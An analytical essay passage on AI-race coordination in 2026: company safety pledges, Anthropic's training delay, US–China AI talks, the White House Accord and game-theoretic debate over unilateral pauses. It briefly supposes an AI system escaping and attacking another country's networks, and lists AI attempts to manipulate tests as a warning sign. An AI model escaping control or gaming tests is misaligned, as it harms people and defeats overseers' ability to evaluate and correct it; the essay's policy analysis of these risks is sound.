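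Anthropic has since carried out the unconditional part. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff now have access like an employee's, and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). This was the nearest thing in 2026 to a company following a rival's move, although public pressure may also have influenced OpenAI. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

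At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice by delaying the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and was not reacting to an incident. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay.

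### What the governments agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. According to the American account, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. According to the Chinese account, the countries can continue their dialogue and "AI must be kept under human control". Neither government accepted a limit on development, and the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure, like those the United States and the Soviet Union used in the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

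A channel for reporting incidents can be useful in an assurance game. If an American system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from thinking the attack was deliberate. But the channel carries only what each side chooses to report, so it would not expose a secret project.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have since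 agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

| Offer or agreement | What it promises | Condition | Follow-up by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing; it asks for tools to pace AI | None | Amodei adopted its aim in September |
| Amodei's first step, September | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | None | Evaluators from METR have started |
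| Amodei's second step, September | Limits on the pace of progress | Other companies accept them, with government support | No common limit; Anthropic delayed one model |
| Trump–Xi meeting, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | None stated | Next exchange due by November |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None; the accord is voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December |

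Only one promise in the table would require several companies to slow down. It is also the only one with a demanding condition, which nobody has yet met. The year's events therefore don't include a case in which a company knew its rivals had stopped and had to decide whether to join them.

### Sincerity, market power and cheap talk

The most favourable reading is that the companies mean what they say, and the costs they have accepted are some evidence for it. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, which gave them a strong reason to play down the danger. Anthropic's delay also fits this reading, but it doesn't test the conditional offer, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. A company gains from protecting its weights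 against thieves whatever its rivals do, so a harmony game may explain some of the delay.

Critics see Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a leader protecting its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei himself argues, among other things, that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without their losing commercial advantage. A slowdown that preserves the developers' current ranking benefits the leader most. That makes it harder to explain why OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed so quickly, unless all four companies expected the rules to burden smaller ones more.

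A commercial motive would also make a voluntary pact less stable. Companies that restrict output to keep prices high are in a textbook prisoner's dilemma, since each can earn more by secretly selling extra. If AI companies wanted a slowdown mainly for profit, they would need the law to hold them to it. Their requests for legislation are equally consistent with a profit motive and with a sincere fear that somebody else will cheat. A company's support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

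On the most dismissive reading, companies lose nothing by making these offers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House event as an invitation to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Aumann's objection to promises between hunters applies here, since a company that plans to race still gains if its rivals expect a slowdown. A conditional offer also commits a company to little if the condition is unlikely to be met. If a company promises to give up something worth 100 but sees only a 5% chance that its rivals will meet its terms, its expected loss is 5, or zero if it intends to break its word.

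### Whether one company should stop first

If everyone is waiting for everyone else, one company could try stopping first. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a version of this idea in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to the definition that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, supporters of SURA think that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and have no plan for what happens if it does.

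*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's order of preference, which starts with a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, Alexander would want the careful companies to stay ahead, build dangerous systems before anyone else, and use their lead to make those systems safe, because if they had already stopped, the least careful developers would build them first.

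The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in November with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped research on making its AI more capable, move the staff to safety and product work, and invite others to join. If others don't follow, the company would resume.

The two proposals differ in how much a company loses if it pauses and its rival doesn't. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3 (T = 4.6, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1.4), suppose two companies will race unless one of them stops. If the company that stops can never restart, it gains 3 when its rival follows and loses 1.6 when its rival doesn't, so stopping is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 35% likely to follow. If it can resume after a short trial and loses only 0.3, stopping is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 9% likely to follow.

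The dispute is largely about whether rivals would stop too. Alexander doubts that the less careful companies would. Under the RAND payoffs, a company that saw its rival stop for good would also stop, because R is higher than T. If the shared cost were 1, T would be 6.6 and the company would keep racing. Irving's plan would therefore come close to the test described above, at some risk to the company that volunteers. But the result might be hard to interpret, because a rival could keep going because it expects the pause to end soon, or join only to keep the first company from resuming.

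They also differ on the value of a lead. Alexander thinks a careful company that pauses now will have less time later to study the dangerous system itself. Irving answers that its staff would be doing safety work during the pause. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine" of insight in his September essay.

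Irving denies that companies would find it easier to make a conditional pledge, in which each promises to pause when its rivals do. Such a pledge looks safer than either plan because a company never has to pause alone, but honouring it would mean acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies tend not to do. By contrast, a company can define its own pause in terms of its own teams and training runs. Agreed warning signs could make the evidence about rivals less ambiguous. Wagman suggests some, including a sharp rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing power.

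Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback plan amounts in practice to racing. That is a problem for assurance, because a rival that sees a careful company speeding up can't easily tell whether the company wants time for safety or to win. Several companies could each believe they were the careful one, which is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium.

The same disagreement extends to competition between countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would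 resume research, but only as fast as needed to keep China from winning. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows.

### A deal that China would keep

A pause can signal that the United States is serious, but China must also prefer the terms of a deal to a race. Salib and Simon Goldstein therefore proposed in October to offer China something better than permanent second place and to threaten to restrict trade.

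The next table uses illustrative payoffs for China to show why better terms or throttling alone may fail. Better terms raise R by 2. Throttling lowers both T and P by 2, because it applies whenever China races.

| What the United States does | T | R | P | S | Game for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a freeze with China in second place | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Deadlock |
| Adds the threat of throttling | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
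| Offers China room to catch up, without the threat | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Offers room to catch up and makes the threat | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

In the second row, the threat makes China prefer the deal to an open race, so it might well sign, but it would still gain by cheating. For the deal to last, the threat of throttling has to apply to cheating as well as to refusing to sign, and the United States has to detect the cheating.

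The pressure must also stop when China complies. In his November essay, Amodei supports coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does lower R along with T and P, so they may slow China down without giving it a reason to keep an agreement. Lifting them in return for compliance would give China that reason, but it would also help a rival that might later break the deal. The United States would already be taking part of that risk by offering China room to catch up.

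### Why good compliance may mean little

The companies may well meet the White House deadlines, but that would be weak evidence that they would keep to a red line. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may keep treaties because the treaties ask for little. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger gains, but usually make cheating more tempting too, so they need stronger enforcement.

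Suppose an agreement requires two developers to spend x months on extra safety work before each release. The work is worth x to the developer that does it and 2x to its rival, and it costs the developer x²/2. Without an agreement, each would choose one month, because that maximizes its own benefit minus the cost.

| Months required | Gain to each from the agreement | Gain from cheating on a partner that complies |
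|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

A one-month agreement would have perfect compliance but achieve nothing. A three-month agreement would be best for both developers, but it would also give them the most to gain from cheating, and the expected penalty would have to be above 2 to prevent it. An observer who saw only the compliance rates might conclude that the one-month agreement was the successful one.

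The White House Accord may be close to the one-month agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safeguards against weapons uplift in 2025, and Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators before the accord. Hiring an auditor could be a bigger change for some other signatories. The Trump–Xi agreement requires even less, since neither government has to give up any AI project to talk about the risks.

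A good compliance record doesn't prove that a treaty is shallow, because even a demanding treaty can be self-enforcing in an assurance game. To tell whether it is shallow, an observer has to know what the parties would have done without it. If a pact made the leading companies postpone training runs they had already scheduled, that would be much stronger evidence of an assurance game, especially if outside evaluators confirmed the delays and no law yet punished a company that went ahead.
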